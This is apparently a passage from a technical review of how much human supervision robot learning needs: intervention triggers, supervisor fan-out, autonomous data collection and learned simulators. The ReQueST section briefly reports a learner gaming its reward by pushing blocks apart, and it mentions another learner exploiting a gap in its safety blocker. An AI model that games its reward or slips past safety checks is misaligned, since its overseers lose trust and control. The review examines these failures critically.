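| SafetyGymnasium | 3.03 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 3.36 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| MetaDrive | 2.06 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Imitating safe data worked much better in the DSRL tests than it did for Xue and colleagues, where it failed on every task. The comparison is not fair, because the DSRL tests averaged over several cost limits and allowed some violations in a "safe" run. Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the data and applied a fixed standard of ten unsafe steps.

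Discarding the unsafe runs also wastes what they reveal about danger. *Multiple-instance learning*, a technique for data in which one label covers a group of examples, tries to recover it. A safe label means that every step in the run was acceptable. An unsafe label means that at least one step was not, without saying which. If a network gives step t a probability pₜ of being unsafe, and we treat the steps as independent, then

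P(run is unsafe) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T),

where T is the number of steps. Training adjusts the step probabilities until the result matches the labels. A safe label is informative because it applies to every step at once. With 300 steps and a probability of only 1% for each, the formula gives a 95% chance that the run is unsafe, so a safe label forces nearly all of these probabilities much lower. Steps that occur only in unsafe runs are left with the blame.

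In the corridor, suppose the unsafe runs go from position 0 to 10 and the safe ones turn back at 7. The network can learn from the safe runs that positions 0 to 7 are safe and that the danger is somewhere from 8 onwards, but the data don't show which of the last three positions is unsafe. The network might also wrongly treat a harmless behavior, such as swerving left at the start, as unsafe if it happens to occur only in unsafe runs.

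If the supervisor always takes over at 8, every run ends safely and gets a safe label, so the dataset still lacks the violations that the takeovers prevented. The supervisor could instead mark the runs that needed a rescue. This takes little extra work because the system already records takeovers, but the marks would again depend on the supervisor's own threshold and include takeovers prompted only by slow progress.

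Wrong labels can also do a lot of damage. Another DSRL test altered between 1% and 10% of the high-cost runs so that they appeared to have a high reward and a low cost. Several algorithms did worse, and in the SafetyGymnasium tasks one of them lost much of its reward while its cost rose sharply. A tired person labelling videos could make the same kind of mistake by approving a fast, successful run in which the robot briefly came too close to someone.

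## Calling the supervisor only when needed

Labelling runs afterwards doesn't stop a robot from driving off the dock, so someone still has to supervise it while it moves. The supervisor watches the whole run and sometimes operates the robot, which may take only seconds. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats watching and operating as separate burdens and reduces the operating. A person demonstrates the task once. An automatic assistant built on existing vision models then adapts the demonstration to new object positions and collects most of the remaining data, and the person takes over only when the task is about to fail. This cut human operation by a factor of nine to ten compared with standard methods, but the person still watches every run.

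To reduce the watching as well, the machine has to detect when it needs a person.

### Novelty, risk and a budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues introduced ThriftyDAgger, an influential early design, in 2021. It builds on DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the right action in states the learner reaches. ThriftyDAgger hands control to a person when either the novelty score or the risk score is too high.

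The novelty score measures how much several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the same data, disagree about which action to take. The copies tend to agree where the data are plentiful. If five copies propose steering angles of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 degrees, the variance is 0.24. If they propose −20, −5, 0, 10 and 30 degrees, the variance is 276, and the robot is probably somewhere unfamiliar.

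The risk score covers familiar situations where things go wrong. A network trained on earlier runs estimates the chance that the task will succeed after a given action, and the risk is 1 minus that estimate. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) describes this as a value function learned from reaching the goal, and the system calls the person when the value falls below a threshold.

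Such a value usually includes a discount, which can distort the comparison between early and late steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot certain to succeed in 100 steps has a value of 0.37 and a risk score of 0.63. A robot five steps from the goal with an even chance of failing has a risk score of 0.52. With a single threshold, the system could therefore call the supervisor for the robot that is certain to succeed and not for the one that may fail.

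The designer sets the thresholds by choosing a budget, the share of steps on which the person should be involved. For a budget of 10%, each threshold is set at the 90th percentile of the scores from recent steps. Out of 1,000 such steps, 100 exceed the novelty threshold and 100 exceed the risk threshold. Since either score is enough to trigger a call, the robot would have called the person on 100 to 200 of them, depending on how many steps exceed both. ThriftyDAgger has a separate, stricter test for returning control to the robot, which keeps control from switching back and forth when scores are near a threshold.

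A budget limits how much help the robot requests but not how many dangerous steps it takes without help. On an empty dock, the highest-scoring tenth of steps may all be harmless. When the dock gets crowded, the scores rise and the robot calls more often. If the engineers recalculate the thresholds from the crowded days, the calls fall back to the budgeted rate, even if a fifth of the steps are now dangerous.

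### What a false alarm costs, and what a missed danger costs

As with HIRL's blocker, the right threshold depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Suppose a call costs c, a violation costs L, and p is the probability of a violation if nobody helps. If the person always prevents the violation, calling is worthwhile when

pL > c, or p > c/L.

If a call takes one minute and a fall is as bad as losing 1,000 hours of work, the robot should call whenever the probability of a fall exceeds 1 in 60,000. At that threshold, nearly every call is a false alarm even when the system works as intended. No finite loss is large enough to represent a catastrophe, so the threshold drops to zero and the robot has to call whenever one is possible, which near an open edge means continuous supervision.

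A threshold this low also requires a very accurate score. By the rule of three, confirming that a group of situations has a risk below 1 in 60,000 requires observing 180,000 of them without a violation. Published systems set their thresholds using far less data.

Xue, An and Yan illustrate both kinds of error in one simulated drive. When the car was pointing in a dangerous direction, a trigger based on uncertainty gave a low probability of calling the supervisor. They explain that uncertainty depends more on the complexity of the scene than on the danger, and can be low in a dangerous place the learner has already visited a few times. A trigger trained to copy past human interventions gave a high probability of calling at a safe moment, probably because the people it learned from had been overcautious near hazards.

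### Comparing a run with the demonstrations

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error on a real robot arm. Its failure detector, FLOAT, uses the policy's own image features, which are lists of numbers the network computes from each camera picture. FLOAT compares the sequence of features so far with every recorded demonstration and calculates how much the sequence would have to change to match each one. The smallest of these changes is the failure score, so a run that stays far from every demonstration gets a high score and triggers a call to the supervisor.

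The threshold is a high percentile of the scores from successful runs, and the system adjusts it after missed failures and false alarms. (As printed, the paper's rule for this adjustment moves the threshold the wrong way in both cases, presumably because of a slip in the notation.)

The four tasks were pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. In each round, Yu and colleagues used 30 runs to set the threshold and another 30 to test it. They report an average accuracy of nearly 95%, more than 20% above the best earlier detector. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed runs with a warning and the share of successful runs without one.

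A more detailed comparison on two of the tasks gives a better idea of the errors:

| Task | Failed runs with a warning | Successful runs without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring marbles | 97.8% | 91.3% |
| Hanging a mug | 78.0% | 82.5% |

On the mug task, the detector was 80% accurate. It missed more than a fifth of the failures and raised an alarm in more than a sixth of the successful runs. With perfect results on the mango and the towel, the four-task average would be at most 93.7%, so the headline figure probably comes from a different set of runs.

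The detector's warning can also come too late. FLOAT reacts once the run has departed from the demonstrations, and Yu and colleagues show a case where the warning came well after the failure began. A late warning is tolerable for a dropped mug, because a person can put it back. ARMADA is designed for this kind of repair. The arm returns to an earlier position, a person restores the scene, and the run continues. On the dock, the front wheels might already be over the edge by the time the detector warns that the robot has left its usual route.

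Over three rounds of training, ARMADA's success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius, an earlier method that needs someone watching full-time. The "4×" in the abstract compares these gains, not the success rates. Its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, although ARMADA started from a higher rate because its repairs take human effort.

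### Calling when progress stops

*Q-OIL* found that people took over mostly in response to a lack of progress. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, built a system around the same signal. They argue that most human effort in training robot arms goes into runs that are not dangerous but are making no progress.

UniIntervene predicts the result of the current action and gives it a value V, which runs from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at success. It then adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected amount ε per step:

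Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) Σ γᵣⁱ (ε − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ).

Here ΔV is the change in value over one step, i counts back through the last K steps, and γᵣ is a discount that gives older steps less weight. Suppose ε is 0.02, γᵣ is 0.9, and the value has not changed for five steps. The sum is about 0.082. Early in the task, at V = 0.2, this gives R = 0.066. Near the end, at V = 0.9, the same sum gives R = 0.008. Summing over several steps avoids calling the supervisor at every brief dip in value, which often happens when a gripper makes contact or adjusts its hold.

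When R is high enough, the system tries to solve the problem without a person. It searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation, takes a good state that the robot reached later in that run, and uses a second policy to steer towards it. The person handles the problems that the system can't solve this way.

Deng and colleagues tested UniIntervene on five tasks with one robot arm, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. With HIL-SERL alone, the person controlled 34.3% of the training steps. Adding UniIntervene cut this by 57%, to 14.6%, and the share fell on every task. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, which they report as a relative improvement of 8.6%. With 20 test runs per task, that is seven more successes in 100 runs, which could be chance, so the reduction in human control is the more convincing result.

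The experiments also show that good timing isn't enough. On two of the tasks, Deng and colleagues removed the memory of good states and left the trigger unchanged. The trigger remained just as accurate, but success fell from 95% to 85%.

However, a progress score can be a poor measure of danger. A robot speeding along the edge of the dock towards a truck is making excellent progress, even though it may be about to fall. UniIntervene's value function learns from both failed and successful runs, but like a risk critic, it may not detect a danger that is missing from its data. The factor 1 − V also makes the system less sensitive near the goal, which may be where the danger is.

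### A later version, with almost no human control

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, points out that the first version's trigger and recovery policy stay fixed while the robot's main policy improves. Help that was useful at the start may later prevent the policy from practising.

In the new version, a scheduler chooses between three controllers: the learning policy, a controller that steers back towards a successful demonstration, and a task-specific program that moves the arm using estimated object positions. The scheduler learns from the results of its choices and receives a small penalty for using either form of help. The system also tests the policy periodically by making it run unassisted for a stretch. These stretches get longer after several successful tests in a row and shorter after a large deviation or a safety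 interruption.

| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL is another automatic method, which relies on a single demonstration. The results cover five real tasks, with 60 test runs each.

The 0.77% excludes help from the automatic controllers. A person or an automatic controller was in charge for 56% of all training steps. On a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's share grew from 36% to 91%. Without the task-specific program, success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers tried removing it. Some of the human effort has probably moved from supervising the robot to preparing that program.

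Comparing the two papers also shows how much an intervention rate depends on the set-up and the operator. Both experiments used HIL-SERL to teach the same model of arm to wipe a whiteboard, but the operator controlled 30.5% of the steps in the original experiment and 63.1% in the later one.

### Learning from ratings of each call

Xue, An and Yan's system, AGSA, uses the supervisor's ratings to learn when to call. A separate network, the *gating agent*, calls when the estimated long-term value of calling is higher than that of letting the policy continue. The supervisor then controls the machine for a few steps and rates whether the call was justified and whether this stretch of control went better than the previous one.

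The policy doesn't learn from the supervisor's actions, so a clumsy correction cannot teach it bad habits. It receives a reward of −1 for the action just before each call to the supervisor and 0 for its other actions.

However, people rate only the calls that the gating agent makes, so they can give a false alarm a bad rating but can't rate a danger that never triggered a call. The comparisons between stretches of control provide some indirect information about missed dangers, but nobody can point them out if people don't watch in between.

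Xue, An and Yan tested AGSA with real people. Students with little or no experience of a driving simulator supervised a learning car for 20,000 steps. Random control delays and changes of speed imitated a poor remote connection. Collisions and leaving the road counted as safety violations.

| Method | Who decides when to intervene | Steps involving the person | Violations in training | Success in testing |
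|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | Person | 100% | 64 | 17% |
| RLIF | Person | 100% | 63 | 19% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Machine | 86.5% | 55 | 0% |
| Failure detection | Machine | 47% | 66 | 0% |
| BCVA | Machine | 64.5% | 74 | 6% |
| AGSA | Machine | 39.5% | 51 | 40% |

These percentages count watching as well as driving, so they measure human time better than the share of steps under human control does. AGSA needed the least human time and had the fewest violations, but the conditions favoured it because the experiment used unreliable supervisors, which AGSA was designed for. A trained supervisor with responsive controls would probably have prevented more violations than the students did under PVP and RLIF. Even AGSA's 51 violations in 20,000 steps, or about one in every 390, are far too many for a real car.

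Participants rated the concentration AGSA required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF. They also felt less anxious with AGSA, which the researchers attribute partly to not being directly responsible for violations, though someone would have to be responsible for them on a real dock.

### Who can step in without a call

If the trigger misses a danger, the outcome depends on whether someone is watching and has the means to intervene.

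| System | What normally starts an intervention | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| ARMADA | Failure detector | Take over when assigned to a robot; restore the scene |
| UniIntervene | Lack of progress, with automatic recovery first | Take over whenever necessary |
| UniIntervene++ | Learned scheduler | Override any controller for safety |
| AGSA | Gating agent | Pause or stop the experiment, or decline a call |

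UniIntervene++ has the lowest rate of human control and the most explicit override. Lin and colleagues keep human takeover outside the scheduler as a final safeguard, and say that people used it mainly early in training, when the policy could still enter unsafe states. Deng and colleagues likewise write that people remain important for rare or unsafe failures that the recovery policy can't handle. AGSA's participants could interrupt the experiment because a simulator, unlike a car on a real road, can pause at any moment.

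On the ring task, UniIntervene++ trained for 131 minutes, and the person controlled 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds in total. But for the override to work, someone had to be ready to use it throughout the 131 minutes.

### Three per cent control, full-time watching

*Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap between controlling the robot and watching it. The team trained a two-armed wheeled robot to place bread on a plate, sweep up litter, and carry bread between two tables. The robot started with a fixed policy and learned small corrections to it in 25 to 40 minutes per task. An operator with a virtual-reality headset could override the learned corrections at any time.

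The operator controlled 15% to 20% of the recorded steps early in training, but only 0% to 3% near the end. From these figures alone, a reader might conclude that the robot hardly needed a supervisor any more.

But Gong and colleagues state that every run requires a supervising operator. The operator was told to step in when failure was imminent but still recoverable, for example when the gripper began to release the bread before it was over the plate, so they had to watch the approach to catch that moment. In a 30-minute session with an intervention rate of 3%, the operator would control the robot for only 54 seconds but would have to watch it the whole time.

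If the supervisor watches the whole time and is in control for a fraction h of it (the intervention rate), each minute of human control takes 1/h minutes of supervision. This is 5 minutes at a rate of 20% and 33 minutes at 3%. As the policy improves, the supervisor works the same hours but spends more of them only watching, which reduces attention and makes rare dangers easy to miss. A supervisor who misses every danger never intervenes, so a falling intervention rate may even be caused by inattention.

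The intervention rate is useful for judging how much the policy has learned and how much of the dataset comes from human actions. To estimate labour, researchers also need to record how long a supervisor had to be present, how much of that time they had to watch, and how quickly they had to respond.

### How many robots one person can supervise

If a robot can safely run unattended between calls, the supervisor can help another robot. Researchers who study human-robot teams call the number of robots one person can handle the *fan-out*.

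Suppose a robot can run alone for a time N before it needs help, and each intervention takes a time I. One full cycle lasts N + I, and the supervisor is busy for I of it. The number of such cycles that fit into the supervisor's time is

(N + I)/I = N/I + 1.

The extra 1 is the robot the supervisor is currently helping. If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. That minute must include the time the supervisor needs to understand the scene as well as the time at the controls.

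False alarms reduce the fan-out quickly. If they double the number of calls and each takes as long to handle as a real call, N falls to 4.5 minutes and the fan-out to 5.5.

The formula assumes that the ten robots take turns, each calling just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one. Real calls come at irregular times. If each robot needs help a tenth of the time, independently of the others, then when one robot needs help, the chance that at least one of the other nine also does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%.

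A standard queueing model can estimate the delay. It assumes that the time each robot runs between interventions and the length of each intervention are exponentially distributed, with means of nine minutes and one minute. With ten robots, the average wait before help starts is about two minutes, and the supervisor is busy 83% of the time. With five, the wait is about half a minute, and the supervisor is busy only 48% of the time. A short wait therefore requires a supervisor who is often idle.

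The calls may not be independent either. If it starts to rain on the dock, all ten robots may call within the same minute. The last one then waits about nine minutes, a delay that the calculated average doesn't reflect.

A robot rolling towards an edge can't wait even half a minute for a supervisor. Robots can therefore share a supervisor safely only if each one calls early enough to stop and can then wait without danger. For a robot that has to be watched the whole time, N is zero and the fan-out is 1. Mistaking the 3% intervention rate from the mobile robot study for the share of time the robot needs attention would give a fan-out of 33 instead.

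### Sharing people across a fleet

ARMADA queues calls from several robots and assigns the earliest one to the next idle operator. Yu and colleagues ran three towel-folding robots at once, in 20-minute rounds. Compared with a single robot, this produced more than twice as many human corrections in the same time, and the resulting policy did better in a scene it had not been trained on. But people still had to restore the scenes by hand, and none of the calls was urgent.

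Answering calls in the order they arrive can be dangerous. If one robot calls because it has wedged a box against a wall, and ten seconds later another calls because its brakes are slipping on a ramp, the supervisor should go to the ramp first. Fleet-DAgger, which Hoque, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, ranks robots by a priority score instead. The score can combine constraint violations, the policy's uncertainty and the estimated risk of failure, and the available people are sent to the robots with the highest scores. The ranking depends on the scores being accurate, so a robot heading for an unfamiliar edge could be ranked last if its policy's uncertainty is wrongly estimated as low.

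In large-scale data collection, each person has supervised far fewer robots than the fan-out formula might suggest. Google DeepMind's AutoRT system, described in 2024, collected data with a fleet of mobile robots in office buildings, and each person supervised three to five of them. The supervisors stayed within sight of the robots and could stop them with a physical switch, so they divided their attention among the robots and did not rely on them to call for help.

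In Waymo's driverless taxi service, a car in a confusing situation can request advice from a remote worker, such as which lane to use around a blocked road, but the car continues to do the driving. One worker can serve many cars because nobody has to watch each car between questions, whereas the safety driver in Tempe had to watch one car continuously. The number of remote workers per car depends on how often the cars need advice and how long each answer takes. That number can't be used to estimate how many people it would take to prevent an untested policy's mistakes, because a car can't request advice about a danger it has failed to detect.

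## Replacing the supervisor with automation or simulation

A robot that requests help still needs a person to respond. To do without that person, engineers can let the robot collect data unattended, program corrections in advance, or move dangerous trials into a simulator. Each approach can save a lot of operating time, but someone has to build and maintain the supervisor's replacement, and the intervention rate doesn't measure that work.

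### Learning from the robot's own successes

In the simplest kind of autonomous collection, engineers train a policy to imitate human demonstrations, let it run on its own, and train a new policy on the demonstrations and the successful runs. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) tested how much human effort this saves. The study used five simulated tasks and two real ones, hanging a roll of tape on a hook and placing a plastic nut on a peg. It included more than 10,000 real-world evaluations and over 100 hours of autonomous collection.

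Adding the robot's own successes improved performance by about 10%, and the benefit usually levelled off as the robot collected more. Collecting a few more human demonstrations instead usually helped more. In the tape task, a policy trained on 20 demonstrations succeeded in 44% of 100 attempts. Adding 40 autonomous successes raised this to 55%, a difference that could be due to chance, and adding 320 left it below 50%. Adding 30 more demonstrations instead raised it to 80%.

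On some tasks, adding autonomous data worked better than adding demonstrations. For the nut, 50 demonstrations and 250 autonomous successes gave 64%, while 100 demonstrations gave 53%. In a simulated task of putting a soup can in a basket, a policy that started with two demonstrations improved from 16.5% to 78% over three rounds of autonomous collection, while five demonstrations alone gave 54.5%. But recording three more demonstrations probably takes a few minutes, so the autonomous rounds save effort only if nobody has to supervise them.

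Failed runs were surprisingly hard to use. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from both successes and failures did no better than imitating the successes alone. It did help to have a person record new demonstrations from the starting positions where the robot had failed.

A robot can also look for unfamiliar situations itself, so nobody has to design a collection script. In *Efficient Self-Supervised Data Collection for Offline Robot Learning*, Endrawis, Leibovich and colleagues (2021) had a simulated arm repeatedly pick the most novel state from a sample of its records and try to reach it again. This produced better training data than random actions did. The simulator put the cube back after every episode, and no movement could hurt anyone. A real robot that sought novelty this way on the loading dock might drive off the edge.

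### Labels, resets and drift

Keeping only the successful runs requires a way to detect success. Mirchandani and colleagues first considered folding laundry, then reduced the task to folding one sock. They trained a success detector on 200 demonstrations and 700 hand-labelled runs, and it was still wrong on 10% to 20% of validation examples.

That error matters most when the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose the detector misjudges 15% of successes and 15% of failures. If a policy succeeds in 30% of 1,000 runs, the detector accepts 255 real successes and 105 failures, so 29% of the accepted runs are mislabelled. If the policy succeeds in only 5% of runs, the mislabelled share rises to 77%. The learned policy in Google DeepMind's AutoRT fleet succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 21% for scripted policies and 82% for people operating the robots remotely, according to *Physical AI*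 (2026), a survey of the field.

Mirchandani and colleagues tried a shorter, stiffer sock and a table with more friction. They then replaced the sock task with hanging an oven mitt on a hook, because a program could check for success from the colour of a few pixels. Making a task simple enough for a program to judge also takes human work, and it limits what the robot can learn.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, now do some of this judging, but they need checking too. *RADAR* (2026) describes how an earlier system that relied on a single model judgement accepted failed runs as successes, and replaces that judgement with three stages of visual questions.

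After each run, something has to put the objects back. Mirchandani and colleagues warn that if even 1% of resets fail, a person has to spend considerable effort monitoring the scene. At that rate, a robot doing one-minute runs has less than a 1% chance of working for eight hours without a failed reset. If the system detects a failure, a person only needs to visit briefly, but an undetected failure can spoil every later run until somebody notices. The oven mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach about once in 100 runs until the team tied a string to it.

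Language models have made reset programs easier to write. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents build them from existing tools for detecting objects and planning movements. In *REVOLVE* (2026), a language model drafts the reset programs and people refine them by hand.

Recent attempts to run robots unattended have had mixed results. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) used a language model to choose tasks and judge success during a six-hour run of 456 episodes. A person had to restore the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average, and the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), one person did not label successes but still monitored three or four robots and reset their scenes.

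The best of these results comes from *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025). Its policy reached 100% success on two real tasks within two hours of training without human interventions. After further training, a robot repeated a four-stage task with a graphics card for at least an hour without anyone resetting the task. A task that ends in its starting state needs no separate reset, but few useful tasks end that way.

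The environment can also change while the robot works. Mirchandani and colleagues ran the same mitt-hanging policy 600 times and saw its success rate fall considerably over the day. It recovered after the mitt had rested for several hours, so they suspect repeated handling had deformed it. Anyone who tested an old policy in the morning and a new one in the afternoon could have blamed the new policy for the drop. To avoid this mistake, people have to retest the old policy, replace worn objects, and check the lighting and cameras.

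Success detectors and reset programs do not prevent accidents, because they act only after a run has ended. A string can retrieve an oven mitt, but a robot that falls off the dock may injure someone before any reset begins. Mirchandani and colleagues conclude that autonomous methods of this kind are realistically limited to rigid objects and tasks with easy, safe resets.

### Corrections from a single demonstration

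In HIL-SERL, people mostly take over when the robot arm is stuck, moving the wrong way or about to hit something. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns these situations into geometric rules. Its system, AutoSERL, compares the arm's position with one recorded demonstration and makes the corrections itself.

AutoSERL slides a window along the demonstrated path as the run proceeds. At each step, it finds the point in the window closest to the arm. If that point is more than 2 centimetres away and lies ahead of the arm, a motion planner moves the arm to within 5 millimetres of it. If the arm hovers in one place, the window soon gets too far ahead of it, so the planner moves it forward.

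A separate rule handles jams. If the arm is near the object and has advanced less than 5 millimetres along the path over 20 steps, AutoSERL backs it up to a safe point that people chose before training and replays that part of the demonstration. Once the policy completes a run with fewer than ten corrections, AutoSERL turns off all corrections for the rest of training.

Yuwan Liu's team tested six tasks on two robot arms and compared AutoSERL with SERL, the version of HIL-SERL without human takeovers. SERL and HIL-SERL each started with 20 demonstrations.

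| Task | AutoSERL: minutes to 100% success | HIL-SERL: minutes to 100% success | SERL: success after AutoSERL's training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 | 40% |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| Hanging up a coat hanger | 33 | 48 | 0% |
| Hanging up correction tape | 25 | 60 | 12% |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0% |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0% |

AutoSERL trained for 154 minutes in total, and HIL-SERL trained for 237 minutes with a person ready to take over throughout. Policies trained only to imitate 1 to 20 demonstrations succeeded in 0% to 76% of attempts, depending on the task.

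Robot practice clearly beat extra demonstrations here, which answers part of the negative result from Mirchandani and colleagues. The advantage probably arose because AutoSERL also learns from unsuccessful actions and because its corrections lead the arm to successes it would rarely find alone. Mirchandani and colleagues mostly had their policies imitate successful runs and trained them from scratch on single tasks, so their result does not establish a limit on all autonomous learning.

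But AutoSERL's tasks are the kind that Mirchandani and colleagues already considered feasible. The arm brings one held object to one target, which leaves little to reset, and in the main tests everything started in the same place each time. The team also describes the success rewards as "manually annotated", so a person apparently still had to judge the runs. AutoSERL mostly removes the work of controlling the robot, and reduces labelling and scene preparation much less.

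Yuwan Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AutoSERL can't recover effectively from very varied failures, because it draws on only one demonstration. They suggest training a recovery policy on more data, as UniIntervene does, but note that UniIntervene also becomes less reliable when a failure is unlike those in its training data.

AutoSERL gives no collision counts, so its evidence is much more about learning speed than safety. The rules avoid obstacles only because the person kept clear of them during the demonstration, so they offer no protection against a box left in the way later. Corrections can also make performance worse than having none at all. This happened when the team removed the rule for jams but kept the sliding window, because the window could guide the arm into positions where it was close to failing.

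Turning the corrections off after one good run would be reckless for a robot working near an edge. The HIRL learners forgot dangers they had already learned to avoid, so their blocker had to stay on. A delivery robot could complete one clean run and then, with the corrections off, drive off the dock an hour later.

### Practising danger in a learned simulator

A robot can fall in a simulator without harm, but someone normally has to program the simulator. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead learned a simulator from recordings of people. They used ReQueST, a method that earlier researchers had tried only in simple two-dimensional worlds with automatically generated feedback.

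Their "real" environment was a three-dimensional game that resembles the loading dock. An agent on a platform with open edges has to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The method has five steps:

1. Twenty contractors steer the agent around the platform for eight hours each. They explore as widely as they can and try not to fall off.
2. A neural network learns from these recordings to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions. This network is the simulator.
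3. The simulator generates 500 clips of random behaviour. For each clip, a contractor draws a curve that rises as the agent approaches an apple and drops to its minimum when the agent gets too close to the edge. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the curves.
4. The system searches for behaviour that the reward model rates especially high or low. A contractor rates 200 of these clips too, which exposes errors that an agent could exploit.
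5. In the real environment, the agent uses the simulator to imagine 128 possible sequences of actions, carries out the first half of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again.

People spent 160 person-hours on exploration and 10 on ratings, so about 94% of their time went to steering rather than judging behaviour. The HIRL supervisors needed only 4.5 hours per game, although their games and blockers were much simpler. ReQueST removes the need to watch a learning agent near real danger, but it requires many hours of careful steering instead.

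A standard learner fell off the platform more than 900 times during training, even in the easiest case. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls, which still implies dozens at least. All of them were mistakes by the contractors. Rahtz and colleagues didn't try hard to prevent these mistakes and expect that paying contractors to be more careful would help. The trained ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard learner collected all three.

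Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure after deleting every recording with a violation, and the agent was about as safe as before. This is good evidence that an algorithm can learn to avoid a danger that its recordings never show. The contractors had often steered close to the edge without falling, and the reward model learned from the ratings that being close was bad. Human ratings of imagined clips replaced recorded falls, much as PROCO's written rule did.

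In another version of the game, the distance between two blocks determined the reward the agent received, and touching a block counted as a violation. The standard learner pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward and mostly ignored the apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, because people had rated contact with the blocks as bad. This approach works only if people can recognise the tampering.

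### Where the learned simulator was wrong

ReQueST needs safe recordings from close to every danger, but for some dangers such recordings cannot be made. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where one movement of the gripper would break the cup. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the simulator generalises. On the dock, a contractor might drive near the edge a hundred times on a dry floor, and the simulator would still contain no information about driving on an oily one.

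The simulator was also unreliable within the area that people had explored. Apples faded in and out of view, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to rate a clip zero, meaning neither good nor bad, if it was too blurry to understand. If the simulator had blurred an edge, the agent would therefore have learned that the place was harmless. A more cautious rule would rate unclear clips as bad, though the agent might then avoid any unfamiliar place.

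More human data would help only up to a point. Predictions improved steadily as the researchers added recordings, but even a simulator trained on 100,000 computer-generated runs had the same faults. They suspect the network's design was the main limit.

The researchers had hoped to also use a learned simulator to check whether an agent was safe before deployment. Such a simulator has to stay coherent for a whole episode and closely match the real environment, and theirs did neither. They instead chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the "real" game. On a real dock, those tests would put untested policies near the edge, so somebody would have to supervise them.

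Planning was also slow. Each episode lasted about 15 seconds of game time but took about 15 minutes to run on 50 machines. This delay is workable in a game that can be paused between moves, but not on a robot that is already rolling.

### Newer world models

Researchers now usually call learned simulators *world models*. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reviews recent ones. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in 2025, generates an interactive world in real time and keeps it consistent for several minutes. This greatly reduces the speed and coherence problems that Rahtz and colleagues had. But Genie 3 has no explicit friction value or floor height to inspect, so engineers can check its physics only by comparing its predictions with reality.

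Policies can train inside such a model on imagined runs, with a vision-language model assigning rewards instead of a person. This removes most of the human work in ReQueST's rating stage, but leaves no one to notice if an imagined robot drives through a wall. The monograph warns that a policy can learn to exploit a model's errors, as the Road Runner learner exploited a gap in its blocker.

World models trained mainly on successful demonstrations also tend to predict success too often, because their training data contains few failures. Data from a well-supervised robot would have the same effect, because every approach to the edge of a dock ends with the robot turning back. PlayWorld, a 2026 project, addresses this by letting a robot play with objects unsupervised and training the model on the resulting slips, collisions and near misses. This is sensible for a light arm with sturdy objects,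 but near the edge of a dock it would bring back the danger that the simulator was supposed to remove.

World models can replace some human corrections too. *Learning from Failure* (2026) pretrains its models on about a million samples of human video and adapts them to the robot's runs. The models then generate corrections for the robot's failures, so after 25 demonstrations per task nobody has to show the robot what it should have done. But the corrections come only after the real robot has failed, so they can't prevent those failures.

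Programmed simulators are also becoming easier to build. The Shanghai monograph describes a coding agent, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that turned videos of robot workspaces into simulated scenes and then wrote control programs in them. Of 18 tasks, 10 succeeded in simulation, and 8 of those also worked on the real robots. In a harder test, agents had to rebuild both a scene and the behaviour in it from video. The best of nine systems succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 58.8% for reconstructions made with human help. People therefore still contribute a lot to the simulator, even if they no longer write most of it.

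Training in varied simulations may work better than training in an exact copy of the workplace. In one comparison the monograph reports, policies trained in many varied versions of a scene succeeded 90% of the time in the original, while those trained in a single faithful copy succeeded 25% of the time. Variety can make up for some errors in the simulator, but only for features the designers thought to vary.

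The monograph also points out that recordings used to fit a simulator can't show that it is accurate. Checking a simulated dock requires separate recordings, including some of a loaded robot braking near the real edge. The team could do much of this recording in an empty yard with a painted line for the edge. For the last few metres of the real dock, it would again need a person with a stop button or a barrier strong enough to hold the robot.

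## Why every new policy brings the cost back

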